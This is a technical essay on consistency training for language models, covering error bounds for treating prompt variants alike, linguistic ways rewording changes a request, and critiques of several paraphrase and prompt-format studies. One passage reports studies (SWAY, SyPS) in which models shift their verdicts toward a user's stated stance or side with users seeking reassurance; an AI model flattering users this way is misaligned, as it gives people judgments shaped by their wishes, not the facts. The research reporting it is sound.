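Variants that never match a real input can still do harm, even though they add no forced error, because the bound assumes a model flexible enough to learn any rule that respects the sets. In another version of the robot's sorting task, different shades of gray marked the left and right sides, so a mirrored scene never matched a real one and the forced error was zero. But the mirror-invariant network could tell left from right only by learning the shades, and it succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network. Including unnatural paraphrases in a set could likewise lower a model's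 accuracy.

### Why the bound applies to prompts

Rotations and reflections form a mathematical group. Each has an inverse that undoes it, and performing two in a row gives another rotation or reflection. Changes to prompts don't form a group. Shortening a prompt, for example, removes words that no general rule can restore.

However, the proof requires only a partition, in which every prompt belongs to exactly one set. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) defines invariance this way for any reflexive, symmetric and transitive relation, with no group involved. A perfectly invariant model can use nothing about a prompt except which set it belongs to.

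Perfect training on linked pairs merges whole chains of prompts into one set, as with the alarms and reminders earlier, so even a few wrong links can force a large error. Suppose a chain has ten equally common prompts, where the first five call for an alarm and the last five for a calendar entry. Only one of the nine links (11%) joins prompts with different answers, yet by the bound the forced error is 50%.

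### When the right answer is a matter of probability

Many prompts have no single right answer, and language models produce probabilities anyway. Let $w_i$ be the share of variant $i$ within a set and $p_i$ the ideal distribution over responses to it. If the model must use one distribution $q$ for all of them, its average excess loss is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q),$$

where KL is the divergence from the first section. It measures how much worse $q$ predicts the ideal responses than $p_i$ does. Write $\bar p=\sum_i w_i p_i$ for the weighted mean. Splitting $\log\frac{p_i}{q}$ into $\log\frac{p_i}{\bar p}+\log\frac{\bar p}{q}$ and averaging gives

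$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q)=\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)+\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p).$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q=\bar p$, so the best shared distribution is the weighted mean. The remaining sum is the weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the loss that no invariant model can avoid. Nielsen (2021), in *On a Variational Definition for the Jensen-Shannon Symmetrization of Distances*, traces the result to work by Robin Sibson in 1969.

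The forced loss also equals the entropy of the mean minus the mean of the entropies:

$$H(\bar p)-\sum_i w_i H(p_i)=I(V;Y), \qquad H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

Here $V$ is the variant, $Y$ is the right answer and $I(V;Y)$ is their mutual information. *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) sets out this identity. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) explains that mutual information is the drop in average log loss that comes from observing a variable. An invariant model behaves as if it could not observe the variant, so it misses exactly this drop. The drop is zero only if all the $p_i$ are the same, which is the definition of task equivalence.

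Suppose a shop's assistant knows only that a jacket "keeps off the rain", and customers ask equally often whether it is water-resistant and whether it is waterproof. Let the ideal probability of "yes" be 0.9 for "water-resistant" and 0.3 for "waterproof". The best shared probability is 0.6, and the forced loss in bits is

$$H(0.6)-\tfrac12\big[H(0.9)+H(0.3)\big]\approx 0.971-\tfrac12(0.469+0.881)\approx 0.30 .$$

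Giving two equally common variants the same answer loses at most 1 bit, which happens when the right answers are certain and opposite. If the assistant must answer yes or no, it is wrong 20% of the time when it treats the questions separately and 40% of the time when it answers "yes" to both.

Merging two questions can cause a loss without lowering accuracy. If the ideal probability for "waterproof" were 0.6, "yes" would be the better answer to both questions, so accuracy would stay the same. The model would still lose about 0.09 bits, because it would be too unsure about one question and too sure about the other. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) extends the bounds of Wang and colleagues to calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In the paper's experiments, calibration was worse when the imposed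 symmetry did not fit the data.

For numerical answers scored by squared error, Wang and colleagues show that the best shared answer is again the mean and the forced error is the variance within the set. If the ideal length is 40 words for "Briefly, three causes of the 2008 financial crisis" and 160 for the same request without "Briefly", the best shared length is 100 words, which is 60 words off for both.

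### Training may miss the best shared answer

Real methods can do worse than the minimum, for example when the training weights don't match how often people use each version. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the general objective as the expected distance between a model's outputs on two randomly drawn versions of an input, so the weights depend on how the versions are drawn. If a paraphrasing program writes nine versions of the "water-resistant" question for every version of the "waterproof" one, the mean moves from 0.6 to 0.84. If customers are still evenly divided between the two questions, the loss rises from 0.30 to 0.53 bits.

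Hejabi and colleagues use the same identity to prove that, without an answer key, training phrasings toward each other pulls them all to the average of the model's current predictions, good and bad alike, rather than the average of the ideal ones. Their own method takes a majority vote, but the majority answer can be wrong. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, more than half of the variants gave the same answer on 68% of the examples, yet the resulting labels had an F1 score of only 38%.

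Training toward one reference version, as Irpan and colleagues do with the clean prompt, places all the error on the other versions. If the "water-resistant" question is the reference, the model learns to give "yes" a probability of 0.9 on both questions. The loss is zero on "water-resistant" and 1.49 bits on "waterproof", an average of 0.74 bits.

The reference version keeps its answer even if hardly anyone uses that version. If 90% of customers asked whether the jacket was waterproof, the best shared probability would be 0.36, with a forced loss of 0.10 bits. Keeping "water-resistant" as the reference would raise the loss to 1.34 bits, about thirteen times as much. The larger loss is acceptable if there is a good reason to prefer the reference's answer, for instance because the other version adds a cue that should have no influence. A designer who picks the reference only because it came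 first in a dataset has no such reason.

The error remains when training matches a model's internal activity instead of its output. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) introduces methods that compare hidden states or attention weights between clean and wrapped prompts. If the states that determine the answer become identical, the model gives the same answer to both prompts.

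### What a finite penalty weight changes

So far the model has been perfectly invariant, but most methods only penalize differences. Squared distances show the effect most simply. Let $a$ and $b$ be the ideal probabilities for two equally common variants and $x$ and $y$ the model's. Training minimizes

$$\tfrac12(x-a)^2+\tfrac12(y-b)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(x-y)^2 .$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives

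$$x+y=a+b,\qquad x-y=\frac{a-b}{1+2\lambda}.$$

Increasing $\lambda$ shrinks the gap without changing the average, but no finite $\lambda$ closes the gap completely. With $\lambda=1$, the gap between the jacket questions falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.5.

| What the model learns | "Yes" to "water-resistant" | "Yes" to "waterproof" | Excess loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
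| Separate ideal answers | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Penalty with λ = 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Best shared answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| "Waterproof" as reference | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| "Water-resistant" as reference | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.74 |

A weak penalty causes little error when a prompt is wrongly included in the set. With $\lambda=0.1$ the gap shrinks by a sixth, but the squared error is only about 3% of what full invariance would cause. The score of Pres and colleagues instead applies a fixed penalty whenever two responses differ, so the best policy keeps a distinction in full if it is worth more than the penalty and drops it otherwise.

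Lowering the divergence penalty helps only if another part of the loss uses the right answer for each variant. When labels are copied across variants, as in PPCL, wrongly including a variant teaches the model the wrong answer for it even if the penalty is zero.

### When a doubtful variant is worth including

Leaving a variant out also has a drawback. Statisticians face the same choice when they decide whether to pool data from different groups. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes that too much pooling can bias an estimate, while too little makes it unstable.

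*Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (Petrache and Trivedi, 2023) derives a bound on a model's error. With a finite collection of changes and enough data, treating $k$ of them as harmless shrinks one part of the bound about as much as having $k$ times as many training examples. Another part grows as the model treats more changes as harmless, because some of them alter the answer. For exact invariance, the bound has a single minimum. The changes need not form a group, so the argument can apply to prompts. But Petrache and Trivedi do not expect a bound this general to be sharp, so a designer cannot use it to decide how many variants to include.

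A simpler result can decide individual cases. Suppose a model's own answer to a variant scatters around the ideal value $\alpha$ with variance $v$, and the rest of the set would give it the answer $\theta$. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) shows, for the equivalent problem in statistics, that replacing the noisy estimate with the shared one lowers the expected squared error exactly when

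$$(\theta-\alpha)^2<v .$$

A variant should go in the set if the set's answer is closer to the variant's ideal than the model's own answer usually is. For example, if the set's answer is a 0.6 probability of "yes" and the model's own answer has a standard deviation of 0.15, then $v=0.0225$. A variant whose ideal is 0.7 should go in, because the squared distance of 0.01 is less than $v$. One whose ideal is 0.8 should stay out, because the squared distance is 0.04.

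Moving only halfway toward the shared answer triples the tolerable squared distance, to $3v$, so the variant with an ideal of 0.8 now benefits. Reducing the penalty weight for a doubtful variant can therefore be better than fully including or excluding it.

Designers rarely know $\alpha$, but they can estimate how often a kind of change alters the right answer. Call that chance $d$. Let $e$ be the model's error rate on such variants if they stay out of the set, and $b$ its error rate on the prompts already in it. Assume that a variant in the set gets the set's answer, which is wrong whenever the variant calls for something else. The error after inclusion is then $d+(1-d)b$, which is lower than $e$ when

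$$d<\frac{e-b}{1-b}.$$

If the model errs on 10% of the original prompts and 16% of the variants, including the variants helps only if fewer than about 7% of them change the correct answer. Ordinary typos may well stay under that limit, but a paraphrasing program that turns alarms into reminders may not. If following the wrong reading does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, as it might in a question about a dose, the limit falls to about 0.6%.

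The limit also falls as models become less sensitive to wording, because $e$ approaches $b$. Sadrieh's large models varied much less across templates than the small ones, so a set that wrongly includes some variants could help a small model and harm a large one.

These calculations count errors only on the prompts in the set, but training can also change how a model responds to other prompts. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, found that invariance training made models less responsive to edits that changed the answer, even though every variant in the training set provably kept its answer. Training on a set with a forced error of zero can therefore still make a model worse on prompts outside the set.

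## When rewording changes what is asked

Linguists have described many ways a small change of wording alters a request, and a designer can use their descriptions as a checklist, but nobody has measured how often most kinds of rewording change the right response.

### Near-synonyms, quantifiers and negation

Words that seem interchangeable often differ in scope, the range of things they cover. "How much of this painkiller can I give my dog?" and "How much of this painkiller can I give my chihuahua?" may concern the same animal, but only the second implies that it weighs two or three kilograms. A good response to the first depends on the dog's weight, so a good response to the second warns that even a small amount may be too much. Wahle's doctoral thesis, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2025), treats "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick"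 as roughly equivalent in many settings. They are equivalent for someone who wants a note excusing them from work.

Other near-synonyms differ in connotation. "Suggest a cheap gift for my boss" allows for something shoddy in a way that "Suggest an inexpensive gift for my boss" does not. The difference matters when the response has to match a tone or standard of quality, but not when a program only uses the word to set a price limit.

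Researchers sometimes call a change to a prompt trivial even though it reverses the correct answer. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, discusses stories that test whether a model can tell what a character believes. It lists replacing an opaque container with a transparent one among "seemingly trivial" changes to such stories. But a character who looks at a transparent container can see what is inside, so her belief changes. A model that keeps its old answer is not sensitive enough to the wording, although the review lists the example under "prompt hypersensitivity".

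Switching a sentence from active to passive can change a request when the sentence contains quantifiers such as "every" and "one". If there are ten editors, the natural answer to "Every editor reviews one chapter. How many chapters do we need?" is ten, but the natural answer to "One chapter is reviewed by every editor. How many chapters do we need?" is one. Dropping a "not" is a more obvious change and nearly always matters, as does changing "maximum" to "minimum" in a coding task. A program that sorts messages by topic can ignore all of these changes, because "I can't open the app" and "I can open the app" have the same topic.

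### Presupposition and unusual wording

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, like the existence of exactly three causes in "What were the three causes?" "Did the new tablets cause my rash?" asks whether the tablets caused the rash, whereas "Why did the new tablets cause my rash?" presupposes that they did. A good response to the second question should point out that the tablets may not be to blame. You can recognize a presupposition by adding a negation, since "I don't know why the tablets caused my rash" still takes for granted that they did. The difference is harmless when the presupposition is true and both sides know it, as in "Why does ice float?"

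Unusual wording can suggest something that the sentence doesn't state. The philosopher Paul Grice called such suggestions implicatures and explained them by the rules that cooperative speakers follow. One of these rules, the maxim of manner, is to be clear, brief and orderly. When someone departs from it, listeners look for a reason. The answer to "How do I stop the server?" is the standard command. "How do I cause the server to stop?" is longer and odder, so the person may have tried that command without success or may need an indirect method. The odd wording means little if the writer is still learning English.

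The same maxim leads listeners to assume that a speaker tells events in order. "I restarted the router and lost the connection" and "I lost the connection and restarted the router" are true in the same circumstances if "and" has only its logical meaning. But the first suggests that the restart may have caused the problem, and the second suggests that it was an attempt to fix it. That difference matters for diagnosing the fault but not for listing the topics in the sentence.

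### Questions, assertions and commands

"Can you translate this letter?" is phrased as a question about ability, and "Translate this letter" is a command. Both call for a translation when a letter is attached, but without one the first may be a real question, and a good response would be "yes", perhaps with a list of languages. Wahle makes a similar point with "Can you pass the salt?", which works as a request in conversation.

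Turning a question into an assertion affects a model's verdict even when it shouldn't. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) added a user's stance to a question, phrased as a statement, a question or a command, at three levels of certainty. They compared how often a model gave an answer when the stance favored it and when the stance opposed it. Their score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of these two frequencies, so 0 means the stance had no effect and 1 means the model gave the answer ten times as often when the stance favored it. When Llama 4 Scout judged which of two answers was better, confident commands scored 1.83, or about 68 times as often. Stances phrased as questions scored close to 0 at every level of certainty.

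The stances added no new facts, so the verdict should not have changed. If the training compares only verdicts, a designer could therefore group "Is the first answer better?" with "The first answer is better, I'm sure". But "Argue that the first answer is better" is a different task and should stay out of the group.

A user who changes "Is my interpretation reasonable?" to "Can you reassure me that my interpretation is reasonable?" is asking for comfort as well as a judgment. *SyPS* (2026) measures how much such requests increase a model's tendency to side with the user. On one dataset, the increase was 0.224 with the original request and averaged 0.198 with two paraphrases, so most of the effect did not depend on the exact words. The best responses to the two questions may differ in warmth, but they should give the same judgment.

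### Politeness, technical terms and translation

Adding "please" to a request rarely changes what is asked, but polite English often replaces a command with something vaguer. A user who writes "Fix this paragraph" is asking for a new version, while one who writes "Could you have a look at this paragraph?" may want only comments and might dislike finding the text rewritten. Users who write in slang may want the same facts as users who write formally, but in a different style. That difference matters if the response is a letter or an explanation, but not if it is a number.

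Technical terms are evidence of who is asking. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same condition, so they are interchangeable in an exam question. In an open conversation, the first is more likely to come from a patient and the second from a clinician, who need different explanations. Many technical terms also have no exact everyday equivalent. "Vertigo" is a sensation of spinning, whereas "dizzy" can also mean faint. Changing "I feel dizzy" to "I have vertigo" therefore adds a symptom that suggests an inner ear problem, and the reverse change removes it.

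Translation forces some changes because languages differ in what they require speakers to express. Wahle notes that Chinese verbs don't change form for tense, so readers rely on context or added words to tell "I eat" from "I ate". A prompt that passes through Chinese could turn "I took these tablets. Can I drink alcohol?" into "I take these tablets. Can I drink alcohol?", and the second version calls for a more cautious answer. Turkish and Finnish each use one pronoun for "he" and "she". Losing that distinction can matter in a question about someone's risk of a disease, though not in one about their train.

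### Synonyms and syntax in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) compare changes in vocabulary with changes in grammar. They tested 23 models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) and AMEGA (open questions about clinical cases). To change the vocabulary, they had a Llama model replace words with synonyms, instructing it to preserve the meaning and any specialist terms. To change the grammar, they used a parser to find which transformations each sentence allowed, such as active to passive, and had the same Llama model carry one out.

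| Test | Average drop with synonyms | Average drop with new syntax |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, in points) | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD (F1, in points) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on abstract grammar. They describe the rewritten questions as truth-conditionally equivalent to the originals, which would make any drop in performance a failure of the model.

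Kostić and colleagues' own example casts doubt on this. An MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The right option is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory. The synonym version changes it to "Ladder of necessities". It also changes the wrong option "Expectancy-value", another established name, to "Anticipation-benefit". A student who knew the theory might still guess correctly, but the question no longer tests whether the student recognizes its name. The rewriting model did not follow its instruction to keep specialist terms, and Kostić and colleagues describe no check by human readers that would have caught the error.

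The results suggest that such damage was common on MMLU. Every model with an original accuracy above 60% lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, and the ranking of models hardly changed. We would expect a loss this uniform if the rewriting had spoiled some questions for every model. On SQuAD, where the rewriting model had to leave the answer's words in the passage unchanged, substituting synonyms did only slightly more harm than changing syntax. The tests differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive. Rewriting the MMLU questions but not the answer options would show how much of the drop came from rewriting the options.

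The syntax changes carry a smaller risk. The listed conditions for making an active sentence passive cover its subject, object and verb, but not its quantifiers. "Every editor reviews one chapter" meets these conditions, but the passive version, "One chapter is reviewed by every editor", suggests that all the editors review the same chapter.

Claiming that the variants were truth-conditionally equivalent therefore did not justify expecting the same score, at least on MMLU. Even accurate synonyms can change whether a statement is true when the question is about a name. For example, "Maslow called it the hierarchy of needs" is true, but "Maslow called it the ladder of necessities" is false.

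### Why the kind of rewording is a weak guide

*Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer classification. A language model reworded the instructions for 120 tasks in 26 ways, from swapping synonyms to changing word forms, and five models then attempted the tasks. The score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The median gain was 1.26% for vocabulary changes and 1.19% for syntax changes, so the two hardly differed in this study.

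The better-known result is a median gain of 6.7% for Mixtral 8x7B and 5.5% for the smaller of two Llama 3 models. But for each example, the calculation keeps only the rewordings that beat the original and takes their median. If the original scores 0.5 and four rewordings score 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, the rewordings are no better on average, but the calculated gain is 0.15. The figures show what someone could gain by picking a successful rewording, and they don't show that rewording helps in general.

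Some of the rewordings also changed the task. Adding "concise" to "generate a headline" raised the score from 0.60 to 0.78. Replacing "Determine how people feel about this text" with "Determine whether the sentiment expressed is positive, negative, or neutral" also helped, presumably because it names the permitted answers. A model that responds differently to these versions is following its instructions, so training it to ignore the difference would be a mistake, even though a system built to produce paraphrases made both changes.

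The effect of a type of rewording also depends on the model. On summarization tasks, changes to word forms, which include replacing "should" with "must", raised Command R+'s score by 23.6% but lowered the smaller Llama 3 model's score by 16.4%. Models also don't always produce the type of rewording they are asked for. In a later study in Wahle's thesis, human annotators found that ChatGPT succeeded 82% of the time when asked to change the order of words, but only 34% when asked to replace a word with a phrase or a phrase with a word.

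*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It takes prompts used for grading answers with models, groups them by six features, including verb choice, syntax and length, and tests whether any feature explains how well different models agree. None explained agreement better than a random grouping. Each group covered only five paraphrases, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

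These studies measure how much models react to a rewording, not whether they should. A designer can decide what to check based on the kind of change, but has to consider the particular prompt and how it will be used to decide whether the variant belongs in the set.

### Checking reworded patient descriptions

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) checked the meaning of reworded questions before measuring sensitivity to the rewording. They had GPT-4o-mini reword each of 200 multiple-choice medical questions in ten ways, leaving the answer options unchanged. These included expanding abbreviations, changing active to passive, reframing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones.

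Three models trained to recognize entailment then compared each variant with its original in both directions. A variant passed if at least two of the models gave entailment a probability of 0.85 or more each way, with a low probability of contradiction. This test can catch differences that embeddings often miss, such as the difference between a patient who has chest pain and one who denies it. Of the 2,000 variants, 1,776 passed. Two language models and a clinician reviewed these, and the clinician reinstated eight that the language models had rejected, bringing the final set to 1,761.

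The 16 models tested, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, changed their answers on 7% to 17% of the variants on average, depending on the model and dataset. Reframing the question and replacing clinical language with everyday language were among the most disruptive changes. Abbreviations and switching from active to passive voice generally had less effect. Medical training did not reliably make models more consistent.

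These variants give a better reason to expect the same answer than those of Kostić and colleagues, because the options and the correct diagnosis stayed fixed. However, a single clinician made the final judgments and reviewed only variants that had passed the entailment test, so nobody knows how many of the 224 rejected variants were wrongly excluded. The set also suits exam questions better than open conversations. If a chatbot's training compared whole responses, pairing a clinician's description with a patient's would teach it to explain the diagnosis to clinicians and patients in the same way.

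### Separating purpose from phrasing

A model should react to a change of purpose but not to a mere change of phrasing. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, measure both at once. Let $I$ be the user's purpose, $p$ the prompt that expresses it and $v$ a number taken from the model's response. The variance of $v$ splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(v)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[v\mid I]\big)}_{\text{purpose}}+\underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(E[v\mid p]\mid I)\big]}_{\text{phrasing}}+\underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(v\mid p)\big]}_{\text{remaining variation}} .$$

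Suppose, as an invented example, that two phrasings of one purpose get average answers of 10 and 12, two phrasings of another get 20 and 22, and repeated answers to any one prompt have a variance of 4. The averages for the two purposes are 11 and 21, so purpose contributes 25 to the variance. Each phrasing is 1 away from the average for its purpose, so phrasing contributes 1. Purpose therefore accounts for 83% of the total variance of 30, phrasing for 3%, and variation between repeated answers for 13%.

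Kunievsky and Evans applied this to 15 everyday questions. They gave each question three purposes by changing one detail, such as the number of boxes to move. They wrote each question in 50 ways and collected 50 responses to every version.

| Question | Model | Purpose | Phrasing | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks needed for a number of boxes | Llama 70B | 80.5% | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Trucks needed for a number of boxes | Llama 8B | 2.4% | 4.8% | 92.8% |
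| Days a supply of the drug prednisone will last | Llama 70B | 94.7% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Travel time to Miami by air | Gemma 12B | 2.6% | 20.1% | 77.4% |
| Travel time to Sydney | Gemma 27B | 1.1% | 37.9% | 61.0% |

The smaller Llama model's answers look steady across phrasings of the question about trucks, but they also barely change with the number of boxes. A test of invariance alone would not detect this failure. But a low share for purpose isn't always a fault. For example, if the starting cities are about equally far from Sydney, the answers should hardly differ.

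The phrasing share reflects phrasing alone only if all 50 versions of a question have the same purpose. GPT-4o-mini produced the versions by translating each question through two other languages and back into English. Kunievsky and Evans assume that this changes the form but keeps the intent, because translation aims to preserve meaning. At least one of the two languages had to be Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, because their distance from English produces more variety. That distance also creates more chances to lose a distinction such as tense.

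Two further steps weaken the assumption. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether each result kept the original intent, so it may have missed the kinds of error it tends to make. Kunievsky and Evans then used embeddings to select the 50 most dissimilar versions out of 500. If 5% of the 500 had changed in meaning, those 25 would probably lie farther from the rest than ordinary paraphrases. In the worst case, all 25 would be selected and make up half of the final 50.

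Small shifts in meaning could explain some of the larger phrasing shares. The question about Miami asks for "the total travel time" with a flight. If a translation came back as "How long is the flight?", the model would be right to leave out the time spent getting to the airport and give a smaller number, but the decomposition would count the difference as sensitivity to phrasing.

Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge that even people find it hard to write several prompts without subtle shifts in meaning. As an alternative, they had GPT-4o-mini write prompts in the role of a survey participant, and they report similar patterns for two Llama models. But some of GPT-4o-mini's scenarios differ from the original questions. Boxes that originally went from San Francisco to Chicago now go from Chicago to San Francisco, and a question about income tax has become one about a grocery budget. The similar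 patterns therefore don't confirm that the rewritten prompts kept the original intent.

The prednisone question gives better evidence for the assumption. The large Llama model's answers depended strongly on the quantity of the drug but hardly at all on the phrasing. If many translations had changed the dose or the schedule, the answers would probably have varied with the phrasing too. The assumption therefore looks sound for that question but is unproven for the travel questions. People could check it by reading the 50 versions and marking those that ask for a different quantity.

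### The objection from convention

Someone might object that most of these differences are too fine to matter. Few users think about whether to write "list" or "name", and they expect the same result from either. If so, convention makes it right to treat near-synonyms alike, even if their dictionary definitions differ. Wording that users choose at random also leaks no information in Sher and McKenzie's sense. Another argument is fairness. Kunievsky and Evans point out that phrasing often varies with dialect or education, so a model whose answers depend on phrasing can disadvantage some groups.

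The objection holds for words that users choose without regard to what they want. Which words those are depends on facts about users, and intuition is a poor guide to them, since many people rated "85% lean" and "15% fat" beef differently. Under the earlier rule for doubtful variants, with its example limit of about 7%, a model could ignore a distinction that 2% of users intend but not one that 20% intend.

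Which words count as equivalent also depends on who uses the product. Most people may say "dizzy" and "vertigo" interchangeably, but doctors do not, so a convention that suits a general chatbot could do harm in a hospital. Users can also set a convention aside, as in "Set an alarm, not a reminder," where the request depends on the difference between the two words. A program that generates variants should never swap words that the prompt contrasts.

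## When layout and order carry information

Layout and order can be part of the request in a prompt. Reformatting and reordering look safer than rewording because they leave most of the words alone, but they can still change the request. Many such changes are harmless, including most changes to the spacing and punctuation around an exam question.

### How FormatSpread defines equivalent formats

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a tool that measures how much a model's accuracy varies with prompt format. It generates formats from a grammar, a fixed set of rules for building templates. The basic unit is a field with a descriptor (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon and a space) and a slot for the text. The rules can change the separator, the descriptor's capitalization, and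 the spacing or dividers between fields. For answer options, they can also change the numbering (letters, digits or Roman numerals) and the brackets around it.

Sclar and colleagues treat two formats as equivalent if the same rules produce them, they use the same descriptors apart from capitals, and any smaller parts are also equivalent. "Passage: " and "PASSAGE - " are therefore equivalent, but "Passage: " and "Text: " are not. They deliberately excluded synonyms for descriptors to keep the meaning the same, which probably rules out some harmless variants. The rules don't change the text in the slot, so a poem or a piece of code keeps its line breaks in every template.

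The spread is the difference in accuracy between a model's best and worst formats on a task. The median spread over all tasks and settings was 7.5 points with ten random formats per task. In an extreme case, it reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model.

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) applied the same kinds of format change to newer models. On ten tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Even the two large models varied by 8 to 10 points on some tasks. The earlier limit on wrong inclusions is therefore lower for these models.

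Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, tested whether people treat such formats as equivalent. They made eight versions of each prompt by adding or removing two spaces and capitalizing the descriptors. Three participants then answered true/false questions in all eight versions. Two gave inconsistent answers on 0% and 1.3% of the questions. The third gave inconsistent answers on 16.3%, but the rate was even higher, 23.8%, when the same version appeared eight times, which suggests lapses of attention. The sample is small, but the repeated version makes this a better check than most sets of variants get.

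Training may not work even with a sound set of variants. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on varied formats. Accuracy rose, but only one model had a significantly smaller spread in accuracy across formats than with ordinary prompting. Adding a Jensen-Shannon penalty gave a larger spread and lower accuracy than fine-tuning alone. They trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited the effect. Asking the same question in several formats and taking the majority answer worked better, cutting GPT-4.1's spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points.

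Some of the measured sensitivity may come from the format of the answers rather than their content. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compares five families of templates that aim to change only the form of the output. Over 140,000 responses from four models, differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could read the answer. A model that gives the right answer in the wrong format needs training on output formats, and training it to keep its content consistent across prompts would not help.

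### Whitespace, capitals and templates that matter

In Python, indentation determines which lines a loop repeats. This program prints 6:

```
total = 0
for x in [1, 2, 3]:
    total += x
print(total)
```

If the last line has the same indentation as the one above it, the program prints 1, 3 and 6. A tool that tidies the spaces in prompts could therefore change the right answer to "What does this print?"

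The exceptions can be hard to foresee. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose rules for metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's output changes as it should when the input changes in a known way. One proposed rule for YAML, a text format common in settings files, was that adding spaces, tabs or newlines to the end of a document should not change what a program reads from it. The researchers kept a rule only if two of them agreed that it applied, and they kept this one.

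In three hours of automatic testing, the rule raised 141 alarms, all false and with the same cause. When a YAML text block that begins with "|" or ">" has no final newline, added whitespace can become part of the text. Qian and colleagues used ChatGPT to restrict the rule to documents that already end in a newline. This removed the original pattern of false alarms, but another three hours of testing produced 162 more alarms. A designer who adds or trims trailing whitespace in prompts relies on a similar rule, usually without a test that could reveal the exceptions.

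Whether a layout change matters can also depend on how the text is used. Reordering an XML element's attributes should not change its meaning, but Qian and colleagues note that it can change the text a program writes out. As with the request for JSON, this is a problem only if the training compares the exact text.

Capitals can distinguish words, as in "Does this rule apply to us?" and "Does this rule apply to US?" They can also add emphasis. "Why was the MARCH invoice late?" suggests that the other invoices were on time, so a good response would look for something unusual about March. FormatSpread preserves both uses by changing capitals only in descriptors.

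A template can signal what kind of response the user needs. In a chat, "Is it safe to take ibuprofen after drinking?" calls for some explanation, because the answer depends on the amount and the person's health. If the prompt ends with "Answer (yes or no):", the user probably needs a single word that a program can read. Even bare "Question:" and "Answer:" labels suggest an exam or a quiz, where a short answer is enough.

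Adding answer options changes a question more than changing its punctuation does. One of Kang and colleagues' examples asks what machines can do that humans cannot, and offers "fail to work", "perform work", "answering questions", "see work" and "fly". GPT-4o picked "fly", "answering questions" or "perform work" depending on the spaces and capitals, which is a failure of consistency. Without the options, the question has many better answers, such as running for months without rest. The open and multiple-choice versions should go in the same set only if the training compares something that both responses contain.

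### Why model judges disagree with themselves

Developers often use a language model to grade other models' responses. The same judge can appear to give a different verdict when the prompt asks for "yes" or "no" instead of a rating from 1 to 5. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma-3-12B rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" to the yes/no version.

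Feldhus and colleagues traced which internal components influenced the answer in each format. Some components in the middle and late layers were active in both formats, while others, mostly near the output, were active in only one. They hypothesize that the shared components form the judgment and the others turn it into a number or a word. To test this, they recorded the shared components' activity during a prompt that got a top rating and copied it into a yes/no prompt that would normally get a negative answer. If the shared components carry the judgment, the answer should become positive.

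Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in at least 99% of cases on three of the five tasks. Results for the other four models were mixed. Gemma-3-27B changed its answer in 97% of cases on sentence similarity but in fewer than 6% on every other task, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in at most 25% of cases on any task. Feldhus and colleagues think the output components in these models reject the copied pattern. They acknowledge that the shared components might instead work differently in each format, although other tests support their explanation. The evidence is therefore strong for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and suggestive for the other four.

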